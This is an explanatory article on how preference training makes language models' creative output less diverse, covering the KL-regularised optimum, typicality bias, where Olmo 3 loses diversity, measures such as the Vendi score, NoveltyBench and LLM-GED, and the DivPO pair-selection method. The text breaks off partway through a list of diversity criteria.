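# Training language models on preferences while keeping their creative output diverse and original

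## Why does training on preferences make creative output more alike?

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws one according to those probabilities. Developers first train the model only to predict text, which produces a base model. A base model continues whatever text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. To make it answer requests, developers train it further on demonstrations, preferences or rewards. This stage is called post-training, and it produces an instruct model, the kind used in chatbots.

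Post-training makes single answers much better but tends to reduce diversity, meaning how much a model's responses to the same prompt differ. Researchers call this loss diversity collapse, or mode collapse, after the mode of a distribution, which is its most probable outcome. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) attribute part of the loss to the tastes of the people who supply the preferences. In the paper's opening illustration, five separate requests for a joke about coffee all return the same pun, about a coffee that got mugged. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that on prompts for which every option should come up equally often, more than 94% of calls produced the same option. On some of these prompts, the favoured option led by more than 14 nats (units of natural logarithm), which is odds of over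 a million to one.

Someone who wants one correct answer loses little by this. Someone who wants ten plots to choose from may get one plot ten times.

### From text prediction to preferences

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect example answers from people or a teacher model, then train the base model to give those answers high probability. This step doesn't compare better answers with worse ones.

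*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard next step, which is collecting preferences. The SFT model writes two responses to one prompt and a person picks the better one. This gives a preference pair, with one response labelled chosen and the other rejected. To turn these picks into numbers, developers commonly assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which each response has a hidden score r and a rater picks response 1 over response 2 with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If the scores are equal, picks split evenly. If one response leads by 0.2, it gets 55% of picks, and if it leads by 2.2, it gets 90%. Developers then fit a model, called a reward model, to the pairs so that its scores reproduce the picks. The reward model can then score responses that no person has read.

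In the last step, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training shifts probability towards whatever scores well. The quantity that training tries to maximise, for each prompt, is

average reward − β × KL(p‖p_ref)

Here p is the distribution of the model in training and p_ref that of the reference model, which is the model at the start of preference training (normally the SFT model). The KL divergence is the average of log(p(y)/p_ref(y)) over responses y that the trained model writes. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they diverge, so the second term, the KL penalty, penalizes the model for moving away from the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It should keep the model's responses close to the kind of text the reward model learned from,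 since the reward model is accurate only on such text, and it should maintain diversity by keeping the model from collapsing onto single high-reward answers.

Many recent models are also trained with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to the same prompt and scores them. It raises the probability of responses that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of those below it.

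### What the KL penalty keeps

The best possible answer to this trade-off has a closed form:

p(y) = p_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it in a few lines. Write the objective as a sum over responses, add a multiplier for the condition that the probabilities sum to one, and set the derivative with respect to each p(y) to zero. What remains is log p(y) = log p_ref(y) + r(y)/β + a constant, and taking exponentials gives the formula. Training of this kind keeps the reference distribution and tilts it, exponentially, by reward.

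Suppose a prompt has only three possible story ideas. The reference model writes them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the reward model scores them 1.0, 1.0 and 0.8, and β is 0.1. The third idea scores 0.2 lower than the others. Dividing that gap by β gives 2, so the third idea's weight shrinks by a factor of e² ≈ 7.4 relative to the other two. The weights are then 0.5, 0.3 and 0.027, and dividing by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.60, 0.36 and 0.03.

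The third idea has gone from one story in five to one in thirty, even though raters only mildly prefer the first idea to it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of 0.2 means that they choose the first idea over the third only 55 times in 100. A smaller β would make the third idea rarer still. With β at 0.05, it would appear in under half a percent of stories.

The first two ideas are equally good, and their ratio is still 5 to 3. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) explains why this happens in general. Moving probability between equally rewarded answers doesn't change the average reward, so only the penalty determines their proportions, and it is smallest when those proportions match the reference model's. A good idea that the reference model rarely writes therefore stays rare. The paper also covers repeated training, where each round uses the previous round's model as its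 reference. The tilts multiply, so two rounds at β = 0.1 are equivalent to one round at 0.05.

Reward alone does nothing to preserve diversity. Without the KL penalty, a model that writes only the first idea receives an average reward of 1.0, and so does a model that splits its output evenly between the first and the second. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards one answer to the maximisation of expected reward itself. On this account, the KL penalty only counteracts that pressure, and developers have to tune it carefully.

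The formula also describes an ideal that a real network may not be able to reach. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines what happens in that case when the reward is 1 for a valid answer and 0 for an invalid one. Suppose training can reach only two models. One covers many ideas, gives a valid answer 95% of the time and is 0.5 nats from the reference. The other repeats one safe idea, gives a valid answer 99% of the time and is 3 nats away. With β at 0.1, the broad model scores higher, 0.90 to 0.69. With β at 0.01, the narrow model scores higher, 0.96 to 0.945. When β is low enough, any small gain in reliability outweighs any loss of range, even though the ideal distribution for the same β would keep all valid ideas in their original proportions.

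DPO (direct preference optimization) aims at the same optimum by a shorter road. Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log(p(y)/p_ref(y)) + β log Z. The Bradley–Terry model needs only differences between rewards, so the awkward constant Z cancels, and the model can learn from the pairs directly, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement-learning loop. With c for the chosen response and d for the rejected one, the loss for a pair is

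L = −log σ( β log(p(c)/p_ref(c)) − β log(p(d)/p_ref(d)) )

When training starts, p equals p_ref, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Each update raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. Pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly get more weight. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting can cause the model to produce degenerate text.

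To match raters who prefer c to d nine times in ten, with β at 0.1, the odds of c against d have to move by a factor of e²², more than three billion. A shift this large is more plausible for whole stories than it looks, because a story's probability is a product over hundreds of tokens and small shifts at each one accumulate. But the loss contains only the two responses of a pair, so it is the same whether or not the chosen response resembles every other chosen response to the same prompt.

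### Raters' liking for familiar text

Zhang and colleagues argue that, when two texts are equally good, preference training in practice always favours the more conventional one. They draw on findings in psychology that people come to like what they have met often and tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. If raters carry these habits into their work, preference data will favour conventional text even where it is no better. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias.

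To put it in a formula they need a measure of how conventional a text is, and they use the log probability that a base model gives it. The reward then becomes

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log p_ref(y)

plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels. Here r_true is the real merit of the response and α is the strength of the bias. Substituted into the optimum, the second term turns into exp(α log p_ref(y)/β), which is p_ref(y) raised to the power α/β. One factor of p_ref(y) stands there already, so

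p(y) ∝ p_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

Any positive α makes the exponent larger than 1. This shifts probability from rare outputs to more likely ones, as lowering the sampling temperature does.

If the three ideas instead have equal true quality, and α is 0.2 and β is 0.1, the exponent is 3. Cubing 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, which become about 78%, 17% and 5% when divided by their sum. The table compares this case with the earlier one and with a third in which both effects operate. Its last row gives the chance that two independent requests return the same idea.

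| | Reference model | Third idea slightly worse, no bias | Equal quality, with bias | Third idea slightly worse, with bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea 1 | 50% | 60% | 78% | 82% |
| Idea 2 | 30% | 36% | 17% | 18% |
| Idea 3 | 20% | 3% | 5% | 1% |
| Two requests coincide | 38% | 50% | 64% | 70% |

Very little bias is enough for this. With α at 0.2, raters would pick the first idea over the second about 53% of the time and over the third about 55% of the time.

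For their main estimate of this bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters score each response for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with the same correctness score and computed each response's average log probability per token under a base model. In a Bradley–Terry regression, the more probable response tended to get the higher helpfulness score. The estimated weight on log probability, α, was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. A response one standard deviation more typical than the other had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being rated more helpful. When they used all 28,283 pairs and controlled for correctness statistically, α was slightly lower, between 0.46 and 0.49.

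*Verbalized Sampling* also reports a second, cruder check, in which five base models without preference training scored 2,500 pairs from each of four preference datasets. The models gave the preferred response the higher probability between 51.6% and 61.7% of the time, depending on model and dataset, compared with 50% by chance. The check doesn't control for quality, so the preferred responses may be more probable because they are better. In one of the four datasets, the labels also come from GPT-4, not people.

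The HelpSteer estimate is better evidence, but it is only indirect evidence for the claim about stories, because its raters judged helpfulness, not creativity. Equally correct answers can also differ in quality. A clear, well-organised answer may be both more probable and more helpful than a muddled one.

The 0.57 also can't go straight into the exponent, because the regression used the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole response. For a 200-token response, dividing 0.57 by 200 gives a weight of about 0.003 on the total. With β at 0.1, the exponent is then 1.03, far below the 3 in the example. Even this small bias can have a large effect, because the log probabilities of whole stories differ by many nats. If two 200-token stories differ by half a nat per token, this bias multiplies the odds in favour of the more typical one by about 17.

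The exact power law also requires the reference model to be the one used to measure typicality. In ordinary practice, the reference is the SFT model, while the base model is used to measure typicality. The optimum is then the SFT model's distribution multiplied by the base model's distribution raised to the power α/β. This still favours typical text, but it is no longer simply a sharpened version of one distribution.

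It is hard to tell how much a preference for familiar text is a preference for coherent text, even by comparing actual stories. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tried to build pairs of stories that differed in predictability but matched in quality, all from Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model. To get the less predictable stories, they either raised the sampling temperature or selected from the model's ordinary output. They then read eight pairs blind. Three of the eight less predictable stories scored 2 or below out of 5 for coherence, all because their logic broke down, compared with one of the eight more predictable stories. In six of the eight pairs, the two readers found the more predictable story both better and more creative. The sample is too small for precise estimates, and four of the pairs were deliberately extreme, but the results give a reason why an honest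 rater with no bias towards the conventional might still favour probable text from a small model.

Developers increasingly use models to do the rating, which could create a loop in which training makes a model's writing more typical and also makes the model prefer typical writing, and its ratings then train the next model. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether training increases this preference. They had successive checkpoints of Zephyr and of another open family, OLMo-2, choose the better of two stories by the other family. Between the base model and any trained stage, the preference for the more predictable story grew by less than one percentage point by their estimates, and by at most about 5 points on the pairs that differed most in predictability. The loop did not appear at this scale and on ten prompts.

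If typicality bias causes much of the loss of diversity, some of the base model's range should still be recoverable. Zhang and colleagues use this idea in verbalized sampling, which prompts the model for several responses together with their probabilities.

### Where in training the diversity goes

All of this concerns the preference stage, but empirically, stories mostly lose their diversity at other stages.

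Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the loss through Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers release a checkpoint after every training stage. They compared 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter size on 15 tasks, from summarisation and mathematics to fiction, and drew 16 responses per prompt from each. Three lines of training start from the same base model:

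- Think models learn to reason at length before they answer. Their SFT data are about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO follows, and then a variant of GRPO with automatically checkable rewards and no KL penalty.
- Instruct models go through the same three stages with broader data, which include answers from several GPT models and leave the reasoning traces out.
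- RL-Zero models skip SFT and DPO. They go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The table gives the change in semantic diversity at each stage as a share of the base model's semantic diversity, which is the average distance in meaning between its responses to the same prompt. The last column uses story prompts from the WritingPrompts collection and gives the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct stories the 16 samples contain. The base model scores 6.9.

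| | SFT | DPO | RL | Share of base diversity kept | Distinct stories after each stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% | 2.9, 2.6, 2.6 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% | 3.2, 2.8, 2.6 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% | 6.7 to 7.0 |

Averaged over all tasks, DPO greatly reduces diversity in the Instruct line but barely changes it in the Think line, where little was left by that stage. On stories, SFT causes most of the loss in both lines. Of the 4.3 distinct stories lost between the base model and the final one, SFT accounts for 4.0 in Think and 3.7 in Instruct. Preference training then reduces the remaining diversity further. In the Instruct line, DPO removes nearly a fifth of the semantic diversity that the stories still had after SFT.

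Nik Khah and Bahreini found a similar split between SFT and DPO when they measured how predictable each checkpoint's stories are to a base model from a different family. Zephyr's stories were 24.9% less surprising per token after SFT and 24.0% less surprising after DPO; for OLMo-2 the figures were 9.2% and 7.0%. Almost all of the change in predictability to the outside model therefore comes with SFT. However, the stories became still more predictable to each family's own trained model after DPO, so the preference stage does keep changing the writing, towards a style specific to that family. The two studies support each other but measure different things, since predictability describes a single text and diversity describes a set of texts.

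The stories also got better. The final Think and Instruct models' stories each beat the base model's in 97.3% of comparisons. Most of the improvement, like most of the loss of diversity, came at SFT, after which the win rates were already 96.8% and 93.1%. GPT-4.1-mini judged the stories, with the order of each pair swapped to cancel its preference for one position. Karouzos and colleagues treat these win rates as supplementary because model judges have known weaknesses on creative work. RL-Zero kept its diversity but won only about half of its comparisons. Its rewards had nothing to do with fiction, so it left the base model's stories much as they were. Its result is therefore not evidence that reinforcement learning on stories would preserve their variety.

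Some of the lost diversity is weaker output that training is meant to make rarer, such as the slightly worse third idea in the worked example. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues could separate the removal of wrong answers from real narrowing among right ones. The share of lost diversity due to real narrowing ranged from under 10% on one programming benchmark to 83% on a test of following instructions. Stories can't be checked this way, so it is still unknown how much of the fall from 6.9 to 2.6 comes from losing bad stories.

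The loss of diversity comes from the Think models' weights, not from their reasoning before they answer. With the reasoning suppressed, the models regained little or no diversity on most tasks. Stories were a partial exception, with semantic diversity rising from 0.199 to 0.245, still less than half of the base model's 0.540.

Not every model's output narrows on every task. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) compares how similar a model's outputs are to one another with how similar the examples are in the data it should imitate, and finds that the outputs vary more than the data for some combinations of model and dataset.

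Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the point in training where diversity disappears is associated with the training data as well as the algorithm. Think and Instruct share a recipe but use different data, and they lose diversity at different points. The comparison is not a clean experiment, though, because Instruct's SFT stage starts from the Think model after SFT instead of from the base model. Diversity has already fallen to 38% of the base model's by then, and Instruct's SFT raises it to 62%. Broader data from more teachers may explain that recovery, but so may simply retraining a narrowed model on something else.

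Still, both lines end at nearly the same level, on stories and on the average of all tasks. The data seem to determine when diversity falls and how steeply, but to have much less influence on the level where it stops. Karouzos and colleagues expect that developers will have to change the training objective, including the KL penalty, to shift that level.

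## How are diversity, novelty and quality measured?

A measure of diversity is not enough to tell whether a change to the training objective has kept a model's stories varied and original, because it doesn't measure novelty. Suppose a model writes ten stories about the sea, each with a different stock plot, such as a shipwreck, a mermaid or a treasure map. The set is diverse, but readers already know every plot. Another model writes ten stories about an octopus auditing lighthouses. Hardly anyone has written about that before, but all ten stories share the same idea.

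Novelty is the distance of one response from a reference set, such as the model's earlier outputs or a collection of human stories, so it depends on which set the researchers choose. The octopus stories have high novelty and low diversity, while the stock plots have low novelty and high diversity.

A story needs more than novelty to be good. The standard definition of creativity, from the psychologists Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger in 2012, requires an idea to be original and effective. The philosopher Margaret Boden defines creative ideas as new, surprising and valuable, and distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. A child who makes up a joke that turns out to be centuries old is creative only in the first sense.

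*Creative Priming* (Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) starts from these definitions and adopts newness to the maker as its standard, because nobody can check most ideas against all of history. In its tests, a response's novelty is its distance from the nearest of 64 ordinary responses that the model gave to the same prompt before training. This measure is weaker than even Boden's first sense, because a fairy tale the model has memorized counts as new if the model doesn't usually produce it for that prompt.

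### Four responses to one prompt

Suppose we have four responses to the same prompt, and the distance between any two runs from 0 (same meaning) to 1 (unrelated). A, B and C are near-copies, each 0.1 from the other two. D is 0.7 from each of them.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | Average over all six pairs | (3 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.7) / 6 = 0.4 |
| Deviation | One response's mean distance from the other three | 0.3 for A, 0.7 for D |
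| Marginal diversity | One response's distance from its nearest neighbour | 0.1 for A, 0.7 for D |
| Distinct answers | Number of groups of equivalent responses | 2 |
| Vendi score | Effective number of different responses | 2.1 |

Mean pairwise distance and the last two rows describe the whole set. Deviation and marginal diversity describe single responses, which makes them useful for training, where each response needs its own score. (Albalak and colleagues use the word deviation for distance from their reference set, which is novelty in the sense used above.)

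Very different sets of responses can have the same mean pairwise distance. Four responses that all lie 0.4 apart would also average 0.4, although a user would probably get more out of them than out of three near-copies and an outlier. Deviation has a similar weakness. A's deviation is 0.3 only because D is far away, and without D it would be 0.1. Marginal diversity avoids this problem but is sensitive to a single duplicate. If the model writes a fifth response 0.1 from D and 0.7 from the rest, D's marginal diversity drops from 0.7 to 0.1, while its deviation only drops to 0.55.

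The Vendi score is the measure behind the earlier counts of distinct Olmo 3 stories. As Karouzos and colleagues compute it, one makes a table of the similarities between all K responses (here 1 minus the distance), divides it by K and finds its eigenvalues λ, which show how the set spreads over independent directions. The score is

VS = exp(−Σ λ log λ)

The Vendi score equals 1 if all K responses are identical and K if they have nothing in common. For the four responses, the eigenvalues are about 0.735, 0.215, 0.025 and 0.025, which gives a score of 2.1. The set with every pair 0.4 apart scores 2.6, so the Vendi score distinguishes the two sets, which the mean distance can't do.

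### Where the distances come from

The simplest measures count words. Distinct-n divides the number of different n-grams (runs of n words or tokens) in a set of responses by the total number of n-grams. It takes little compute, but a model can raise it by paraphrasing.

Embedding measures are meant to compare the meaning of responses rather than their wording. A separate encoder model turns each response into a vector, and the distance between two responses is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Embedding measures and word-based measures can move in opposite directions. On story prompts, Karouzos and colleagues found that a length-corrected version of Distinct rose from 0.23 for the Olmo 3 base model to 0.80 for the final Think model, while embedding distance, their measure of semantic diversity, fell by more than half. The Think model's stories used a more varied vocabulary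 but were more similar in meaning, so a study that only counted words would have reported a large gain in diversity.

The fall in their Vendi scores isn't independent confirmation, because they calculated the scores from the same embeddings. They also measured diversity with a classifier that estimates whether one response entails or contradicts another. A score near 0 means that the responses entail one another, 1 means that they are neutral and anything higher means that they mostly contradict one another. For stories, the score barely changed, from 1.16 in the base model to 1.12 in Think and 1.02 in Instruct. It may be a poor measure of how much the plots differ, because the classifier compares sentences at the same position in two stories, and a different season or a different name for the hero could be enough for a contradiction.

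Embedding-based measures also combine genre, tone, setting and plot into one number. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026) measures some of these separately. It uses a language model to label each story with one of nine genres, one of three styles (descriptive, action-focused or dialogue-heavy) and one of three tones (humorous, somber or neutral), and to list the names in it. A set of stories counts as diverse if it is spread evenly over the categories and the stories share few names. The model's labels agreed with people's 89.9% of the time, close to the 91.6% agreement between people. The labels are reliable but coarse, since two somber, descriptive mysteries get the same three labels even if their plots have nothing in common.

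### Counting distinct answers

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025), a widely used test of diversity, measures how many of a model's answers to a prompt are really different. Its 1,100 prompts should draw different answers from different people. The researchers wrote 100 of them, in four categories: creative writing, matters of opinion, factual questions with many right answers ("List a capital city in Africa") and random choices such as the roll of an imaginary die. The other 1,000 are real requests to ChatGPT that GPT-4o selected as open to different answers. Much of the test is therefore not about stories, and a model could raise its score by making its random choices more even.

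Two responses count as equivalent if a user who has seen one would gain little from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names are equivalent under this rule, whereas Solati Dehkordi and Lampos count new names as a form of diversity. The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of responses by hand and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. To score a model, they go through its responses in order and use the classifier to compare each one with a random member of every existing group. They add the response to the first group whose sampled member the classifier labels as equivalent, or start a new group if there is none. They call the number of groups after k responses distinct_k.

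The paper gives the classifier's accuracy on the 100 remaining pairs as 79% in the main text but 71% in the appendix. If the classifier erred on 20% of comparisons, independently and in both directions, ten equivalent responses would form about 2.0 groups on average instead of 1, and ten entirely different responses would form about 5.5 instead of 10. Errors are probably rarer on pairs that are plainly the same or plainly different, so the real distortion should be smaller, but it would still bring high and low scores closer together.

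Since a model could score well by writing ten kinds of nonsense, NoveltyBench also has a quality-adjusted score. It imagines a user who reads one response and asks for another with probability p, set at 0.8:

utility_k = (1 − p)/(1 − p^k) × Σ p^(i−1) × new_i × u_i

Here u_i is the quality of response i on a scale from 1 to 10, and new_i is 1 if the response starts a new group and 0 if it repeats an earlier one. If A, B, C and D all have quality 8 and arrive in that order, only A and D count, and the score is 4.1. If D comes second, the score rises to 4.9 because more users get far enough to see D. Four distinct answers of quality 8 would score 8. Ten copies of a perfect answer score only 2.2.

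Zhang, Diddee and colleagues drew ten responses per prompt from 20 models released in 2024 and early 2025. The 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 gave the largest number of distinct answers, 6.7 on average, compared with 2.9 for GPT-4o. But its utility was only 2.8, below GPT-4o's 3.3, because so many of its answers were poor. Another small model, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, had the highest utility, 4.6.

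Whereas NoveltyBench applies a discount, Albalak and colleagues discard every response that is too poor or too close to the reference set, then count the distinct answers among the rest. One model they trained for diversity and novelty gave about 33 distinct answers in 64 attempts, but fewer than 8 remained after filtering. The count depends on the thresholds, so they also report results summed over the whole range of thresholds.

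### Comparing plots

The most important difference between stories is often in what happens. *CREATIVEINSTRUCT* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026), which trains a model to mark and write its own more creative passages, introduces LLM-GED (graph edit distance estimated by a language model) to measure this. A judge model turns each story into a graph whose nodes are characters, places, objects and events, and whose links record who acts, who is affected, what causes what and what comes next. Names become labels such as Character1 or Location1, and synonyms count as the same event. The distance between two stories is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and relabellings that turns one graph into the other, divided by the number of nodes and links in the larger graph. The score for a set of stories is the average distance over all pairs.

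The distance between "He entered the room. He saw the body. He ran away" and a version that replaces "room" with "chamber" and "body" with "corpse" is 0. In a story about Alice, moving her breakfast from before she leaves the house to after she leaves gives a distance of 0.45.

The judge reads all the stories in one prompt and estimates the whole table of distances without drawing the graphs or counting edits, and its estimates can be rough. The paper's example compares a dog chasing a cat with a cat chasing a dog, and lists two edits and a score of 0.25. Each graph has three nodes and two links, so by the formula two edits should give 0.40. Sahu and colleagues compared the judge's estimates for 50 stories with distances that a program calculated from extracted graphs. They found no significant difference between the average scores, but this doesn't show that the two methods agree on any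 particular pair.

Their main validation uses 100 pairs of stories in each of four conditions, which they rank from least to most different:

- the same story twice
- a story and a copy with half its words replaced by synonyms
- a story and a copy with its events in reverse order
- two stories written for different prompts

LLM-GED correlated with this ranking at 0.889, compared with 0.852 for the best embedding measure, 0.654 for the Vendi score and 0.231 for Distinct-1. This is good evidence against measuring diversity by counting words, but LLM-GED did only slightly better than the best embedding measure. The researchers chose the ranking themselves, so the comparison doesn't test whether the measures match human judgement.

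The nearest thing to such a check is a separate comparison in the same paper. On its main test set, LLM-GED was 0.545 for the trained version of Llama 3.1 8B and 0.366 for the original. Three readers compared sets of five stories from the two models on 50 other prompts and found the trained model's set more diverse 57.4% of the time, which is not significantly different from an even split. So a large gap in LLM-GED may correspond to a difference readers barely notice.

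### Scoring quality

A response may differ greatly from others to the same prompt because it is brilliant or because it is irrelevant. To tell which, researchers use reward models, language models acting as judges, or human readers, all of which can misjudge unusual writing.

NoveltyBench scores quality with a general reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B. The model's raw scores have no natural scale, so Zhang, Diddee and colleagues converted them to a scale of 1 to 10. They matched the spread of its scores on 2,400 responses to MT-Bench, a set of questions for chat assistants, to the spread of GPT-4's ratings. Stories are therefore scored on a scale made for assistant answers. A reward model can also learn raters' typicality bias and score an odd but good story too low.

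A writing-quality reward model is trained on people's preferences about prose, so it should suit fiction better, but good prose is only part of a good answer. Sahu and colleagues used such a model and also had GPT-5-mini rate coherence, fluency and relevance to the prompt from 1 to 5. After their training, Llama's writing-quality score rose from 5.93 to 6.65 out of 10, while its relevance fell from 3.99 to 3.39 and its coherence from 3.69 to 3.55. The new stories may well be better written but further from what the user asked for, so a paper that reported only one of these scores could make them look like either an improvement or a decline.

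A judge's quality score depends on the criteria researchers give it. The judge in *Creative Priming* scores every response for instruction-following, coherence, completeness, conciseness, clarity and surprise, plus one to three criteria specific to the prompt. A story that deliberately withholds its ending could lose points for completeness and clarity. Because surprise is one of the criteria, the quality score also partly measures novelty, so quality and novelty are not fully separate when Albalak and colleagues combine them.

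Readers are the obvious judges of creative writing, but their ratings are useful only if they agree with one another. In Sahu and colleagues' study, agreement about creativity was high on the 14 prompts that all three readers saw, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.72 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). Kappa was 0.42 for diversity and −0.17 for quality, which is slightly worse than chance, and the researchers dropped the quality judgements from their results. Fourteen prompts is a small sample, and the readers were students in language technology and related fields, not editors. Someone who reads a single octopus story also can't tell that the model writes it for everyone, so it helps to show readers several stories from each model at once.

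### How length distorts the scores

Longer texts repeat more words, so they get lower Distinct scores even when nothing about the writer has changed. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022) shows that scores fall sharply with length on both film subtitles and artificial text drawn from a fixed distribution. A source that picks words with equal probability from a vocabulary of 30,522 would get a Distinct-1 score of about 0.98 on 1,000 words and 0.64 on 30,000.

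The length-corrected version, EAD (expectation-adjusted distinct), divides by the number of different n-grams that such an even source would be expected to produce:

EAD = U / (V × (1 − ((V − 1)/V)^T))

U is the number of distinct n-grams, T is the total number of n-grams, and V is the size of the vocabulary. The even source now scores about 1 at both lengths. Real writers use some words far more than others, so the correction is only approximate for them.

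Length matters a great deal when comparing base and instruct models, because instruct models usually write more. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, argue that length also affects embedding-based measures. An encoder compresses a long text into a fixed-size vector, often by averaging, and this can blur real differences. Longer answers could therefore explain some of the apparent diversity collapse. Karouzos and colleagues checked this for Olmo 3 and found that length did not explain which models were more diverse.

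Cheng and colleagues propose canopy entropy, a measure that includes response length. It adds up the model's uncertainty about each next token, including whether to stop, and averages the total over responses. The result equals the joint entropy of length and text, and its exponential is the effective number of complete responses. Canopy entropy counts every rewording as a new response, so it can't replace measures of meaning. They also found that, after controlling for length, per-token uncertainty tracks semantic diversity nearly three times as strongly in fine-tuned models as in base models. Two models with the same per-token entropy can therefore differ in semantic diversity.

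The distortion gets worse when a diversity score selects the training data. In *Diverse, not Short*, Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues (2025) reimplemented DivPO, which picks diverse responses as the chosen side of preference pairs, for five-sentence stories. They used entropy as the diversity score and kept the 3,000 pairs with the largest entropy gain. The chosen stories were on average 49.9 words shorter than the rejected ones. Checking quality with their reward model, ArmoRM, doesn't correct this, because it also tended to score shorter stories higher.

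Other measures favour long texts. One is divergent semantic integration (DSI), which psychologists use to score creative writing. It averages the distances in meaning between the words of a single text, so it doesn't directly measure how one response differs from another. To correct for this length bias, Deshpande and colleagues rank each story only against stories of the same length. They used 800,000 stories by two models to find the cut-offs that divide the diversity scores at each word count into tenths. A new 60-word story gets a value from 0 to 9 according to where its score falls among those of other 60-word stories. This method works with any score, including a reward model's.

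### Keeping the test apart from the training

If a measure serves as the training reward, a model can raise its score by exploiting the measure's faults as well as by really improving. Shorter answers or rarer words will raise Distinct, and a change of format or tone may be enough to raise embedding distance. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos therefore use word-level and embedding measures only for testing, not in their reward.

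The reward used to train a method often overlaps with the measure used to evaluate it. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), which introduced a reinforcement learning method called DARLING, uses a model to judge whether a second response would give a reader substantially new information. This test is very close to NoveltyBench's test of equivalence, and DARLING's training reward also relies on a classifier that groups equivalent responses. A high distinct count on NoveltyBench is therefore weaker evidence for DARLING than for a method trained on something else.

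Albalak and colleagues test with a different encoder from the one used in training, and with a judge in place of the reward model. This catches tricks that work on only one encoder, but diversity is still measured by the angle between vectors with both. Adding a novelty reward to a method that already rewarded quality and embedding distance raised the mean pairwise distance from 0.26 to 0.34, even with the test encoder. But the number of distinct answers in 64 attempts did not rise (37 before, 33 after, with overlapping error margins), and the judge's quality score fell from 87.5 to 77.3 out of 100.

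## Can choosing different preference pairs keep output diverse?

DPO's loss depends only on the two responses in a pair, so developers can change what a model learns by changing which responses they pair, without changing the loss. They usually sample several responses to a prompt, score them with a reward model, and train the model to prefer the highest-scoring response to the lowest-scoring one. If the highest-scoring story about the sea is usually about a shipwreck, training favours shipwreck stories, even when a story about an octopus scored almost as high.

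### Rare good answers against common poor ones

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, propose a different choice of pairs, called DivPO. They want all good responses to have similar probabilities, so that a small lead in reward doesn't give one response nearly all of the output. For each training prompt, DivPO works as follows:

1. Sample N responses from the model.
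2. Score each one with a reward model.
3. Form a high group and a low group. A threshold ρ sets their width as a fraction of the distance between the lowest and highest score. The high group contains everything within that width of the top, and the low group everything within that width of the bottom.
4. Choose the most diverse response in the high group and reject the least diverse response in the low group.
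5. Train on the pair with the ordinary DPO loss.

When ρ is 0, the groups contain only the best and the worst response, and the method is ordinary DPO. When ρ is 0.5, every response falls into one of the groups.

Suppose the model has written six stories about the sea, with scores from 0.10 to 0.20. If ρ is 0.3, the high group starts at 0.17 and the low group ends at 0.13. The log probability measures how likely the model is to write each story, and here the least likely story counts as the most diverse.

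| Story | Reward | Log probability | Group | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipwreck | 0.20 | −300 | High | Chosen by DPO |
| Another shipwreck | 0.19 | −290 | High | |
| Octopus auditing lighthouses | 0.18 | −380 | High | Chosen by DivPO |
| Drowned town | 0.15 | −400 | Neither | |
| Mermaid | 0.12 | −280 | Low | Rejected by DivPO |
| Incoherent treasure hunt | 0.10 | −420 | Low | Rejected by DPO |

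The treasure hunt is the rarest story, but DivPO doesn't choose it because its reward is too low. DivPO rejects the mermaid story, which is common and poor, and so lowers its probability. It doesn't reject the shipwreck stories, the common good answers that crowd out the octopus story. Their probability falls only indirectly, as the octopus story's probability rises.

Lanchantin and colleagues test three ways to decide which response is most diverse:

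- **Model probability.** The response with the lowest probability under the model counts as the most diverse. This needs no comparison with other responses.
- **Word frequency.** The response whose words are rarest among the responses in its group counts as the most diverse.
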